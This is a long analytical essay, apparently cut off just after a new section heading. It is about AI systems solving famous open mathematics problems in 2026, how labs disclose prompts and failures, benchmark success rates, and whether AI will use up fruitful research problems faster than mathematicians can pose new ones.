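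The October release came closest to what Tao had asked for. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* says that the company drew on recommendations AGMAI had published a week earlier. It lists ten summaries of the model's reasoning, estimates of the computing used and statistics on the number of problems attempted. Leech and colleagues found that the ten results with summaries also came with prompts, but objected that OpenAI called the compressed summaries "reasoning traces". According to Dent (2026), in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, OpenAI said most of the results came from one prompt to one agent, and the average result used about three hours of ChatGPT Pro. There was much less human guidance to disclose for these single-prompt results than for Navier–Stokes.

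But OpenAI's averages are least informative about one of the most important results, which was partial progress towards the Riemann hypothesis. The result rules out zeros of the zeta function in a whole strip where they might have existed. OpenAI says it did not come from the standard procedure, which Leech and colleagues take to mean that the model needed far more than three hours.

Anthropic's best disclosure also concerns the Riemann hypothesis. In August the company said that Claude had tried and failed to prove it, and quoted the instruction that started the attempt. According to Liu, Alpöge's successful proof with Claude in November came as a short note and a Lean formalization of reportedly about 17 million lines. Alpöge also gave a timeline and named an OpenAI result among the sources, so mathematicians know something about where the ideas came from. They know much less about what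 Claude tried along the way or how much of the direction came from Alpöge.

His earlier results with Claude had already drawn complaints. A commenter on the mathematical physicist Peter Woit's blog wrote in September that Alpöge had published no prompts, transcripts or intuition for those results, and believed people had asked for them. Nobody has confirmed that claim. One of the results disproved the Jacobian conjecture with an explicit formula, which a second computer system verified within a day. The formula is easy to check but gives little idea of how anyone might have found it, so mathematicians could have learned more from a record of the search than from the formula.

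Alpöge and Buckmaster posted a Lean library of about 600,000 lines for the unforced Navier–Stokes singularity, but Liu wrote in November that they had not released the numerical part of the proof. Readers need that part to follow the whole argument, so leaving it out is a more basic omission than leaving out a prompt. It is also unclear whether a company is responsible for the omission, since Buckmaster is an academic.

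### Why companies withhold prompts and logs

OpenAI gave no reason for withholding prompts or logs in its September or October announcement, and Anthropic does not seem to have given one either. But when OpenAI hid the raw reasoning of its o1 model from users in September 2024, it said it had weighed the user experience, its competitive advantage and the possibility of monitoring the model through its reasoning. Competitive advantage probably matters most for the Navier–Stokes logs, since a rival could train its own model on millions of successful and unsuccessful messages between agents.

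It explains less about the prompts. OpenAI offered to show all of them to Buckmaster and Alpöge, even though Alpöge works for its main competitor. OpenAI might have accepted that risk as part of a joint announcement, but it can't have considered the prompts too sensitive for any outsider to see. Another commenter on Woit's blog suspected that OpenAI wants to present its model as solving problems alone, and that the prompts would reveal how much guidance it had received. But OpenAI volunteered in the published summary that it had guided the successful group, which counts somewhat against this suspicion.

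Others argue that companies owe no such explanation. Mathematicians have never had to publish their notebooks. One of Woit's readers pointed out that somebody who finds a proof while taking out the bins can just publish the proof. A proof in Lean is also easier to check than most human work. Another reader asked why we should demand more of a language model than of a person.

Woit (2026), in *A Modest Proposal*, had argued that mathematicians should adopt experimental science's standard of describing the setup that produced a result. He mainly wanted mathematicians to learn methods they could adapt, to settle disputes over priority, and to treat a result that took one prompt differently from one that took original human insight. Letting others repeat the search mattered less, since few could afford to. The comparison with human authors also leaves out that they can usually give talks after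 publication and answer questions about what didn't work. The people who ran OpenAI's agents may be unable to do this for a proof outside their field, so mathematicians have to rely on the records instead.

Willison had asked OpenAI for prompts on 1 August, and Tao had spoken publicly about failed attempts well before September, so OpenAI almost certainly knew that people wanted this material when it published the Navier–Stokes proof. Tao was therefore fair to call that release a refusal, but the word was too broad for the industry, since Google DeepMind and Anthropic had both published failures. Four weeks later OpenAI met part of the request, but released prompts for only ten of 372 results.

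AGMAI addressed its recommendations to any AI lab whose models were likely to significantly affect mathematics, which plainly includes Anthropic. Alpöge released the proof of the Riemann hypothesis more than seven weeks after the recommendations appeared, apparently with less information about the search than OpenAI had given for Navier–Stokes.

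## How fast is AI solving open problems?

AI systems solved at least six famous open problems between May and December 2026. Nobody can calculate a success rate from announcements of solved problems, because they leave out failed attempts. Lists of open problems drawn up in advance give better evidence. Mathematicians have also tested AI on problems whose answers they already knew. Those tests measure the systems' ability but don't reduce the supply of open problems.

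### Famous results of 2026

- On 20 May, OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its models had disproved a conjecture about the unit distance problem. Erdős asked in 1946 how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly distance 1 apart, and expected the number to grow only slightly faster than n.
- On 19 July, Levent Alpöge presented a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which he had found using Claude Fable 5. The conjecture said that if a polynomial map in complex numbers has an inverse near every point, it has one overall.
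- On 8 September, OpenAI published its agents' proof of a forced Navier–Stokes blowup. Alpöge and Buckmaster, also using AI, announced an unforced one on 20 November.
- Also on 20 November, Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. The proof has 17 million lines of Lean, probably more than people had ever written, according to Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*. Independent mathematicians ran several checking programs on it and confirmed every step the next day.
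- On 24 November, OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that the exponent of matrix multiplication is exactly 9/4, as Maier (2026) reports in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*. Doubling the size of two very large square tables of numbers therefore makes multiplying them about 4.8 times as much work, compared with 8 times for the schoolbook method.
- In six papers dated 4 December, an OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. It found "exotic" spheres, which match the ordinary four-dimensional sphere continuously but not smoothly. The Poincaré conjecture on the Clay list concerns three dimensions.

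People had solved one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems in the 26 years before September. AI systems then solved two more in less than eleven weeks. The six results on the list are too few to establish that the pace is increasing. The last three were announced within two weeks, but Alpöge had held back the Riemann proof until Anthropic's shares started trading, and OpenAI had already published its faster method for multiplying matrices in October.

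Lean has checked a proof that one exotic sphere exists, which is enough to disprove the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. The papers also say that there are infinitely many, according to GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026). The papers contain a second proof based on "lasagna modules", a tool Kim Morrison developed with two colleagues. In *The smooth 4d Poincaré conjecture is apparently false!* (2026), Morrison was delighted but noted that this second proof had no Lean version yet, "so maybe it is nonsense!" Morrison started a public project to write one and invited readers to set their own AIs to work on it.

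Four of the six results are constructions: arrangements of points, a polynomial map, a fluid flow and an exotic sphere. A construction can settle a question without any general theory. But Leech and colleagues classify only 78 of the 372 results in OpenAI's October release as counterexamples, which suggests that AI is good at more than finding strange examples.

### The Erdős problems

The longest record covers the problems that Paul Erdős left behind, which Thomas Bloom of the University of Manchester began cataloguing on a website in 2023. On 1 September 2026, the site listed 1,217 problems, of which 652 were unsolved and 565 solved. Tao's figure for September 2025 was about 380 solved, so the total had risen by about 15 a month. In the 20 months to August 2025, Quanta Magazine reports, the site changed 111 problems from open to solved, or between five and six a month.

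The rate therefore nearly tripled, but not all of this was new mathematics. The site also marks a problem as solved when somebody finds an overlooked old solution, which doesn't use up an open problem. By February 2026, about 100 problems had changed status with AI's help, mostly through literature searches, according to Scientific American's *Is AI on the precipice of revolutionizing math?*. The earlier figure of 111 also includes some rediscoveries, so the comparison over time still has some value.

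The site also lags behind the announcements. Willems (2026), who tracks it from outside, counted 576 solved problems on 17 October, 313 of them with a Lean proof. The tracker's count rose by 5 in August, by 15 in September and not at all in the first half of October, even though OpenAI released solutions to a number of Erdős problems on 6 October.

The Erdős problems vary enormously in difficulty, and Bloom used to criticise people for treating them as a measure of AI progress. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom therefore describe a harder list of 68 conjectures, all still open when Bloom selected them in August 2026. Each would merit a paper in a high-level journal if a person settled it.

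An AI system gets one attempt at each conjecture, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours, and must prove or disprove it in Lean. It has no internet access but can search 476,000 mathematics papers from 2022 or earlier. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra settled two of the 68 conjectures. Two earlier OpenAI models, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, settled none, as did Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and its successor, Fable 5.1. GPT-6 Astra's attempts at all 68 cost roughly $20,000, or about $10,000 for each conjecture it settled.

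Adamczewski and Bloom then gave GPT-6 Astra further attempts, some with larger budgets, and it settled three more problems, bringing the total cost to over $220,000. One of the three was a question from 1931 that Erdős called "perhaps my first serious problem". It concerns sets of whole numbers in which every selection of members has a different sum. The set {1, 2, 4, 8} has this property, and so does {3, 5, 6, 7}, whose largest member is smaller. Erdős conjectured that the largest of n such numbers is always at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. GPT-6 Astra disproved this by showing that the largest number can be an arbitrarily small fraction of 2ⁿ when n is large enough. While trying to understand the proof, Bloom found a more natural way to express it.

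Repeated attempts at the same problem usually had the same outcome. GPT-6 Astra settled one conjecture in all six attempts and another in all four. It made 172 complete attempts at 56 of the conjectures it never settled. Only three conjectures had mixed results. So a model that fails on a problem will probably fail on it again, at least at these budgets. This strengthens Tao's case for publishing failures, since a list of them would be of little use if success were mostly luck.

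By 29 October, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the benchmark's 68 problems, according to its web page, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). OpenAI's October release accounted for many of the 17. Bloom estimates that AI had solved only three to five Erdős problems of this calibre before August.

AI solved 17 of the 68 conjectures on Bloom's list in about two months, which is strong evidence that it is using up good problems quickly. Bloom chose the problems before anybody knew which ones AI could solve, so no company could have filled the list with easy targets. But the 17 solutions may not be 17 separate advances. Seven of the 68 conjectures concern Sidon sets, in which all sums of two members differ, and a single new insight might settle all seven. One release also accounted for so many of the solutions that the pace over those two months is a poor guide to the next two.

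### Other lists of open problems

Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* collection of open problems grew to 50 at the end of July 2026. Mathematicians contribute problems whose answers a specially written program can check. Epoch normally runs a model four times on each problem, with up to a million tokens of output per run. It adds a solution to its headline count only after a mathematician confirms it (Epoch AI, *About FrontierMath*, 2026).

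This list's history shows how hard it is to count AI's solutions cleanly. AI first solved one of its problems in March, a conjecture that Will Brian and Paul Larson had published in 2019. Brian had tried several times to prove it, according to Epoch AI's *First AI solution on FrontierMath*. Epoch later removed the problem because it was not notable enough. On 1 May the official index still showed at most one problem solved by AI, according to the Metaculus forecasting question *How many problems solved by AI will the official FrontierMath Open Problems*.

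In August Epoch recorded two more solutions and had trouble deciding whom to credit. One answered a question about the Mathieu group M23, a finite symmetry group. Its solvers had used AI but could not separate the AI's reasoning from their own, so Epoch marked the problem as solved by humans. The other was a Hadamard matrix of order 668, a square grid of plus and minus ones in which any two rows agree in exactly half their places. Epoch marked this as solved by AI, although the report credited three people along with Claude. In September Epoch introduced the label "human + AI" and applied it to several problems. It suggests counting these as AI solutions when an analysis allows only two categories.

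A perfect score on this list may not be possible. A program can confirm, for example, that a matrix has the right properties, but if no such matrix exists, there is nothing to submit. Epoch estimates that 10 to 40 percent of the problems have no solution of the required kind, which would leave 30 to 45 of the 50 solvable.

OpenAI's list was much longer, at about 4,000 problems, but the company chose the problems itself and has not said which ones its model failed to solve. By 10 October, 42 percent of the 372 problems with results had a complete Lean proof, according to Leech and colleagues. OpenAI had already withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for research at this level. Nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems.

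One of the major results is a proof that no algorithm can tell, for every polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients, whether it has a solution in fractions. Mathematicians had known since 1970 that no algorithm can do this for solutions in whole numbers. The new proof depends on two other results from the same release, so an error in either would affect it.

OpenAI published nothing on about nine in ten of the problems, which would matter to a mathematician deciding whether to use the model. For the supply of open problems, it matters more that the company published full or partial results on 372 problems in one day, and that most of these results were cheap to obtain. When attempts are cheap, even a system that usually fails can quickly use up the problems it is able to solve.

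### Tests with known answers

The most careful test of this kind is the second batch of First Proof, which Tao singled out in his congress essay. In *First Proof Second Batch*, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) asked mathematicians for problems from their own research. Each contributor had to have a proof of at most eight pages that had never appeared online, and had to agree not to discuss the problems with AI systems except in controlled tests where the provider kept no data.

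The organizers gave the candidate problems to several public models for 30 minutes each, and dropped two that followed too easily from existing literature. They ended up with ten problems, none of which those models had solved. They then ran four systems themselves: OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, and three built on public models by academic teams from ETH Zurich and Aarhus, UCLA, and Princeton. Each system had 24 hours to work through all ten problems without human help.

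This produced 39 solutions, because a technical fault left one system one answer short. Thirty experts graded them as they would papers for a journal, without knowing which system had written which solution. Each solution had two or three referees. The editors then either rejected it or rated it as essentially flawless, needing minor revisions, or needing major revisions.

For seven of the ten problems, at least one of the four systems produced a solution that was either flawless or had errors an expert could readily fix. The best single system got six or seven problems basically right, according to Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet*. Tao puts the computing cost at tens to hundreds of dollars per problem. The academic systems could improve on the models they used, but only at substantial extra cost.

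The time mathematicians spend on a problem doesn't reliably predict whether AI will solve it. Three specialists spent four to five weeks on a question about random heat flow, and one system solved it with a new approach that impressed the referees. Larry Guth of MIT had spent about a third of his working time for two weeks on a question about maps between four-dimensional boxes, and no system made substantial progress on it. Two problems are only an illustration, but they fit Tao's complaint that the limits of what AI can do are unclear.

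The referees also found that many solutions treated routine steps in great detail and passed over the hardest ones. Three systems did useful work in solving a geometry problem, but they relied on adapting a proof that Richard Schwartz, who contributed the problem, had already published for a related one. Several solutions copied his terminology and even his labels without citing him.

These results are weaker evidence about open problems because every First Proof problem had a short proof that somebody had already found. An open problem may need a proof hundreds of pages long, or may have no proof. GPT-5.5 solved none of Bloom's 68 conjectures, although ChatGPT 5.5 Pro was among the systems that did well on First Proof. The two tests differ in other ways too. For example, Bloom's requires a Lean proof, so a model can fail because it can't formalize a correct argument.

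FrontierMath Tier 4 resembles open research even less. It began as 50 very hard questions, 48 of them private, according to Our World in Data's *Share of FrontierMath problems solved correctly by AI models* (2026). Specialists wrote each question to have a definite answer that a computer can check, so a model scores by matching a known answer and doesn't have to prove anything. OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has exclusive access to part of it.

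The best score on Tier 4 was about 5 percent in July 2025. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent on a revised version, and Epoch declared the test saturated, QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). The test recorded how fast the models were improving, but it can no longer show which of the best models is better. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra settled only 3 percent of Bloom's conjectures in one attempt each, so the Tier 4 score doesn't mean that the model can solve nearly all hard mathematics.

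### Success rates and missing failures

Adamczewski and Bloom call the announced solutions "a numerator without a denominator". The table gives the denominator, the number of problems attempted, where somebody has published it. The first row comes from Tsoukalas and colleagues, who ran a proof-searching agent on every Erdős statement that volunteers had by then translated into Lean for a public collection.

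| Problems and attempts | Answers known beforehand? | Tried | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal statements of Erdős problems, one agent | No | 353 | 9 |
| Bloom's hard list, GPT-6 Astra, one attempt each | No | 68 | 2 |
| Bloom's hard list, GPT-6 Astra, all attempts | No | 68 | 5 |
| OpenAI's October release | No | About 4,000 | About 234 claimed in full |
| First Proof, second batch, best of four systems | Yes | 10 | 7 |

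Success rates range from about 3 percent to 70 percent, probably more because of the choice of problems than the choice of model. In March, Tao cited a rate of 1 or 2 percent for the Erdős problems. The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 Pro solves another Erdős problem* describes a database by Paata Ivanisvili and Mehmet Mars Seven that tracks failures as well as successes, and whose results agree with that figure.

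Company announcements often lack a record of attempts. On 1 August, OpenAI announced ten results on problems that had been open for at least a decade, but it did not say how many attempts it had made. The Lean files left no step unproved, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI’s Astra solves 10 long-open math problems and publishes the proofs* (2026). In June, even Epoch, which has no model of its own to promote, stopped displaying failed AI attempts at its open problems.

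Selection can also make AI look weaker than it is. Once AI has solved the easier problems on a list, the remaining ones are harder for it. Bloom chose his 68 from the problems that remained after more than a year of attempts by AI and its users. If somebody picks a new list from the unsolved problems every year, the success rate may stay low even as the models get much better. The fixed budgets have a similar effect. GPT-6 Astra's disproof of the 1931 conjecture didn't count towards its score because it cost $405, above the limit of $300.

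When failures go unreported, mathematicians can't judge how likely AI is to solve the next problem or see where its abilities end. This matters less for the part of Tao's warning about using up good problems. That part depends more on the number of problems solved than on the success rate, because a solved problem is gone however many others the model failed on, and companies have every reason to publish their successes.

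### Counting new problems

Testing the claim that AI uses up good problems faster than mathematicians can replace them also requires a count of new problems, which nobody appears to have published. The Erdős site grew from 1,179 problems in February 2026 to 1,217 in September, but Erdős died in 1996, so the additions are old questions that Bloom has catalogued. Epoch's collection grew because Epoch gathered more problems, so its growth doesn't measure how many new ones mathematicians were posing.

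There is some evidence that AI's solutions lead to new questions. Brian thought a solution to his conjecture would be fairly likely to do so. Leech and colleagues note that OpenAI's partial result on the Riemann hypothesis had already led to follow-up work. But follow-up papers may answer questions as well as raise them, and a few examples can't establish a rate.

Counting good open problems would be difficult even with good records. Someone could collect every question and conjecture that mathematicians state in new papers, but most would attract little attention, and it can take years to see which ones are fruitful. Testing whether AI could supply replacements is no easier. The organizers of First Proof say they have no concrete proposal for measuring whether AI can produce interesting conjectures. Adamczewski and Bloom's benchmark also measures only how well AI solves problems, and they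 quote the mathematician Daniel Litt as saying that finding the statements of crucial lemmas "is often much more difficult than proving them".

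## Can good problems run short when questions are infinite?

Nobody has counted the good new problems that mathematicians pose each year, so Tao's warning of a shortage rests on reasoning about where such problems come from. He did not set that reasoning out formally. Put together from his September threads and his congress essay, it runs roughly like this:

1. People can pose infinitely many questions, but only a few of them are fruitful.
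2. Mathematicians find new fruitful problems largely by working on old ones and noticing where known methods fail.
3. AI systems solve fruitful problems without people doing that work, and also make it harder to notice where known methods fail.
4. So AI removes fruitful problems faster than before, while people replace them more slowly.
5. If this continues, fruitful problems become scarce.

None of these steps requires the supply of questions to be finite. The weakest step is the claim that new problems come largely from people's work on old ones. If new problems have other plentiful sources, AI could solve many problems without causing a shortage.

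### Seawater and the digits of pi

Tao compares mathematics to a country that is short of drinking water despite lying beside an ocean. The ocean's size doesn't help, because making seawater drinkable takes equipment and energy. Similarly, someone has to find out what a question connects to and whether known methods make progress on it before anyone can call it a good problem.

The comparison doesn't suit the word "non-renewable" very well, because rain refills a reservoir, and a shortage depends on whether people use the water faster than it returns. The comparison also breaks down because a problem's value depends partly on what mathematicians already know, whereas chemistry determines whether water is fit to drink. A new technique can make a previously hopeless problem worth trying.

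Tao's example of a worthless question was the value of a remote digit of pi. A better question is whether all ten digits occur equally often in pi in the long run. No amount of calculation can settle it. A proof would need an idea that covers infinitely many digits at once, and the same idea might work for other numbers, such as the square root of 2.

### How mathematicians recognise a fruitful problem

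According to Tao, work on a good problem should tend to reveal insights or connections to other questions. The problem should also be neither so easy nor so hard for known techniques that nobody learns anything from attempting it.

The four colour problem had both features for more than a century. Alfred Kempe published a proof in 1879. Percy Heawood found a mistake in it in 1890, but used Kempe's method to prove that five colours are always enough. In 1912 George Birkhoff introduced a polynomial that counts the ways to colour a map with a given number of colours. Mathematicians still study such polynomials, which also turned out to be related to models of magnetism. The computer proof of 1976 added much less. If a machine had produced that proof in 1880, Birkhoff would have had little reason to invent his polynomial. Tao fears this kind of loss, although such examples are easy to pick with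 hindsight.

Nobody could have known in 1879 what the problem would lead to, but it was reasonable to pursue because mathematicians could see that known methods came close and then failed. Epoch AI looks for similar evidence when it asks the public for unsolved problems that professional mathematicians have seriously attempted. It also rates each problem's notability, which is sensible because finding the remote digit of pi is about as difficult as a question can be but isn't a good problem.

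*The Future of Mathematics*, Avigad's (2026) guest post on Tao's blog, describes how mathematicians ordinarily produce problems of graded difficulty. When a problem is too hard, they make up an easier version, solve it and then vary the details. Avigad says AI can now easily generate results that would have made respectable publications a year earlier. AI has flattened this part of the difficulty landscape, in Tao's phrase, so mathematicians can no longer use the easier versions to learn where known methods fail.

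However, AI might also provide a better clue than the one it destroys. Avigad, who credits the idea to Matthew Ballard, argues that AI has so far solved open problems by tirelessly combining available techniques. If so, a problem that AI seriously attempts and fails to solve probably needs a new technique. A person's failure is harder to interpret, because that person may not have read the right paper. On Bloom's hard list of Erdős problems, repeated AI attempts at the same problem nearly always had the same outcome, so even one failure is informative.

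Sahai (2026), a computer scientist at the University of California, Los Angeles, disagrees about what AI can do, writing in *We're gonna need a lot more mathematicians* that the AI systems he has worked with already produce "beautiful new ideas". The proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November isn't clear evidence for either view, since Alpöge described it as a combination of two ideas but called one of them new and shocking. If Sahai is right, a problem that needs a new technique may remain unsolved only until the next model.

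Mathematicians can use such clues only if they can see where AI fails, and Tao complained that they mostly can't. TheoremDB, a public website still in alpha, keeps permanent records of machine proofs and attempts on open problems. It could show mathematicians part of the boundary between what AI can and can't solve, but only for attempts that somebody chooses to submit.

### A model with invented numbers

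A simple model makes it easier to see what the argument depends on. Suppose there are 1,000 good problems and that AI and people together solve 200 a year. People understand some of the solutions, and each solution they understand leads to 1.2 new good problems on average. The other solutions lead to none. Then

yearly change in stock = solved × (share understood × new problems per understood solution − 1)

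All the numbers in the table are invented, and serve only as an illustration.

| Solved per year | Share understood | New problems per understood solution | New problems per year | Yearly change in stock | Stock of 1,000 lasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 90% | 1.2 | 216 | +16 | Indefinitely |
| 200 | 20% | 1.2 | 48 | −152 | 6.6 years |
| 100 | 20% | 1.2 | 24 | −76 | 13.2 years |
| 200 | 20% | 6 | 240 | +40 | Indefinitely |
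| 900 | 20% | 1.2 | 216 | −684 | 1.5 years |

The stock shrinks when each solution leads to fewer than one new problem on average, counting only new problems that come from solutions people understand. If each understood solution leads to 1.2 new problems, people have to understand about 83 percent of solutions to keep the stock from falling. If each leads to six, about 17 percent is enough. In this model, solving problems more slowly delays the shortage but can't prevent it.

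But the speed of AI matters a great deal if, as Tao argued in his congress essay, people can understand only a limited number of solutions a year. Suppose they can understand 180. That is 90 percent of the solutions in a year with 200, but only 20 percent in a year with 900. In both cases 216 new problems arrive each year. The stock of problems grows in the first case and runs out in about 18 months in the second, even though people understand the same amount of mathematics in both.

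Sahai's proposal would raise that limit. He imagines many research groups, each using AI to help it study an extraordinary set of AI-generated ideas for a term or a year. If every solution needed one group for a year, understanding 180 solutions in a year would take 180 groups. Sahai argues that this work would still need many people even if AI made each of them much more effective, because people have biological limits and deep understanding takes time.

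The model also leaves out delays. Brumfiel (2026), in *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)*, reported on 22 September, two weeks after the announcement of OpenAI's Navier–Stokes solution, that mathematicians were not learning much from it. Other mathematicians soon built on the solution to prove new theorems. Suppose people eventually understand 90 percent of solutions but take three years to understand each one, and have no earlier solutions to learn from at the start. The stock of problems then falls from 1,000 to 400 before the first replacements arrive, and grows by 16 a year after that. Mathematicians would experience those three years as a shortage, but it would end without anyone changing what they do.

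AI would not keep solving 200 problems a year until none were left, because it would tend to solve the easier ones first. If AI and people instead solve a fifth of the remaining stock each year and people understand 20 percent of the solutions, the stock halves about every four years but never quite reaches zero. This is closer to Tao's warning that good problems would become scarce, not that they would all disappear.

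### Harder problems always remain

The simplest objection is that mathematics has no hardest problem, a point Tao made himself in his October slides. As a rough indication of how much is left, the 6 October edition of ProofAtlas' *Top 500 Open Math Problems* (2026) lists 481 of its 500 problems as open, with special cases solved for 243 of them. Most of the other 19 have claimed solutions that are disputed or under review. But the site moves solved problems off the main list, so this count doesn't show how fast the stock is shrinking. The edition also predates the proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

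On 1 December, theHigherGeometer asked on Mastodon which well-known open conjecture is hardest to solve but simplest to explain, and suggested the Collatz conjecture. It says that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly apply one rule, halving the number if it is even and otherwise tripling it and adding one, you always reach 1. Starting from 7 takes 16 steps, but starting from 27 takes 111 and climbs as high as 9,232 on the way.

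Tao replies in part that nobody learns anything from a problem far beyond known techniques until somebody finds a method that makes progress on it. His own work on the Collatz conjecture suggests that he draws the line too sharply, because he learned something from the problem while the conjecture itself was still out of reach. In 2019 he proved that, for any threshold that grows without bound as the starting number increases, however slowly, almost every starting number eventually leads to a value below it.

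The post also points to a narrower shortage. TheHigherGeometer was looking for problems that capture the public's imagination, and thought the Millennium Prize Problems were at or just beyond the limit of what a good popular writer can explain. Specialists may still have plenty of hard problems long after most of the famous, easily stated ones are gone. The famous problems attract students to mathematics, so losing them could matter even if research continued normally.

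### Is a solved problem gone?

The model removes a problem from the stock as soon as anybody solves it. The philosophers De Toffoli and Duede would object to this. They argue in *After Math* (2026) that a certified answer becomes a real solution only when people have a proof they can understand and use. By that standard, a good problem stays in the stock if AI has produced only an unintelligible proof.

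One problem from Tao's own field was at least as fruitful after its solution as before. In 1936 Paul Erdős and Pál Turán conjectured that any set containing a fixed positive proportion of the whole numbers contains evenly spaced runs of every length. Endre Szemerédi proved this in 1975. Hillel Furstenberg gave a completely different proof in 1977 using dynamical systems, and Timothy Gowers gave another in 2001 using a new kind of Fourier analysis. Both later proofs opened areas of research. Green and Tao then used Szemerédi's theorem, along with ideas from those proofs, in their work on primes. Tao told this story in a 2007 essay about what good mathematics is, and he revisited the essay in the Quanta Magazine podcast *What Makes for ‘Good’ Mathematics?*

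Tao's answer is that he fears an AI-generated solution could contaminate a problem like Navier–Stokes. Szemerédi's proof did not stop Furstenberg from looking for another, but a mathematician today may expect an AI system to find the second and third proofs too. An AI solution probably removes some of a problem's value, but not all of it. Suppose a problem keeps half its value if people don't understand its solution. With 200 solutions a year and 20 percent understood, the stock loses 40 problems' worth of value from the understood solutions and 80 from the rest, and gains 48. It then lasts nearly 14 years instead of under seven.

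### A few powerful proofs

Some proofs lead to dozens of new questions and many lead to none, so individual solutions could differ widely from the average of 1.2. Suppose 10 of the year's 200 solutions contain powerful new methods and would each yield 20 good problems, while the other 190 would yield 0.2 each. The average is still about 1.2. If people understand a random 20 percent of the solutions, or 40, they gain about 48 new problems, as before. But if the 40 they choose include all 10 powerful ones, they gain 206, and the stock grows.

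This is a serious problem for the claim that a low rate of understanding must lead to scarcity. Mathematicians have never understood most of what their field publishes, and have always relied on colleagues to tell them which papers matter. The weeks after OpenAI's Navier–Stokes announcement also suggest that people go to the important proofs first. But to choose well, readers need to tell which proofs contain new methods. They can easily miss these methods among large numbers of AI-generated papers, particularly if routine and original steps look alike.

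### Problems from elsewhere

Some good problems don't grow out of solved ones. Avigad gives the example of Bernhard Riemann, who needed to give a lecture to qualify as a teacher and in 1853 offered Carl Friedrich Gauss three topics. Gauss reportedly chose the foundations of geometry, the topic Riemann was least prepared for. Riemann responded with a general way to describe curved spaces of any dimension, which Einstein later relied on for general relativity. It also let people ask whole families of new questions that no one could have predicted from the existing problems.

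Other sciences also supply problems. Auffinger reports that many of the questions he hears from biologists need new mathematics, including topology and number theory. Knot theory helped explain how enzymes untangle DNA, and attempts to understand how gene frequencies drift over time helped motivate new classes of random processes. Auffinger thinks AI might make it easier for mathematicians to enter such fields.

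In the model's bad case, 152 good problems a year from sources like these would be enough to keep the stock from shrinking. Nobody knows whether that number is realistic. These sources weaken the claim that AI can exhaust the supply just by solving old problems, though AI can also work on questions from biology once someone states them precisely.

### Can AI propose the problems?

Computers have been generating conjectures for decades. In the 1980s Siemion Fajtlowicz of the University of Houston wrote Graffiti, a program that searched for inequalities between properties of networks. One of its conjectures was that the average number of steps between two points in a connected network is never more than the size of the largest group of points with no direct links between them. Fan Chung proved it in 1988. A later version of the program kept a new inequality only if it improved on all the earlier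 ones for at least one known network. This removed redundant conjectures, but mathematicians still had to decide which of the rest were worth studying.

In 2022, experiments with machine learning led Yang-Hui He, Kyu-Hwan Lee, Thomas Oliver and Alexey Pozdnyakov to an unexpected pattern in elliptic curves. When they averaged certain numbers attached to the curves, the averages rose and fell in waves, which they called murmurations. The next year, Nina Zubrilina proved a formula for similar waves in a related setting. Such follow-up work is the best evidence that a question was fruitful, but it comes late. In this case, it came after people had noticed the pattern and recognised that it was interesting.

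Later systems judge their own conjectures. In 2024 Gabriel Poesia of Stanford University and colleagues described one that starts from axioms, poses conjectures and tries to prove them. Its training favours conjectures that the system can prove, but only with difficulty. In 2025 Kefan Dong and Tengyu Ma, also at Stanford, trained a language model to pose conjectures that it could only just prove. Both teams wanted to make their systems better at proving theorems. They judged conjectures by difficulty, which corresponds to half of Tao's description of a good problem, that it should be neither too easy nor too hard for known techniques. They didn't test whether the answer would connect to anything else.

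ProofAtlas tries to measure importance more directly. Language models from several developers compare problems in pairs, and a statistical model combines their judgments into a ranking of 1,273 problems. The site publishes the top 500. The criteria include how central a problem is to its field and its possible applications, but also its fame. According to the site, the ranking is not an expert consensus. A language model can learn from the literature that mathematicians consider a famous problem important, but a new problem has no such literature. A good ranking of old problems is therefore weak evidence that AI can identify promising new ones.

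Avigad credits Ballard with the argument that no reinforcement-learning setup could have evaluated Riemann's decisions, because their benefits were diffuse and took decades to appear. This is a strong reason not to train an AI system directly on fruitfulness, but a weaker reason to think AI can't propose fruitful problems. People also have to choose problems long before they see the results, and an AI system might learn from their choices.

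Tao came close to a reply in his October slides, where he wrote that AI's abilities are "extremely jagged". He contrasted its success at solving problems with its performance on tasks that are subjective or have little data. His example of something mathematicians disagree about was which mathematics is interesting. However, he was describing current systems and gave no reason why the gap must last.

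AI could help even if nearly all the problems it proposed were worthless. If one in a hundred were good, 15,200 proposals would replace the 152 problems lost each year in the model. Reading them at ten minutes each would take about 2,500 hours, somewhat more than one person's working year. But ten minutes may be far too little to recognise a fruitful problem, especially when difficulty has become a less reliable clue.

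### Finding good problems faster

People may also get better at this with practice and better tools. Colbrook (2026), in *AIM*, describes a project that began partly in response to the discussions on Tao's blog. Its public list of open problems in applied mathematics gives each problem's precise statement, motivation and references. The motivation matters because it records why somebody thought the problem was worth solving, which neither a bare statement nor a Lean file can show. Colbrook, a mathematician at Cambridge, particularly wants students and early-career researchers to contribute good questions as well as work on existing ones.

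Mathematicians can use AI to test their own ideas for problems too. Someone with a hundred candidate questions could give them all to a leading model, set aside those it answers by routine methods and examine the rest. That sorting might have taken a person years. Attempts on Bloom's list cost roughly $300 each, and at that rate a hundred questions would cost about $30,000. Few mathematicians could pay for that regularly, so most would depend on cheaper models or on other people's records of what AI had failed to solve.

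## What is lost when a proof arrives without an explanation?

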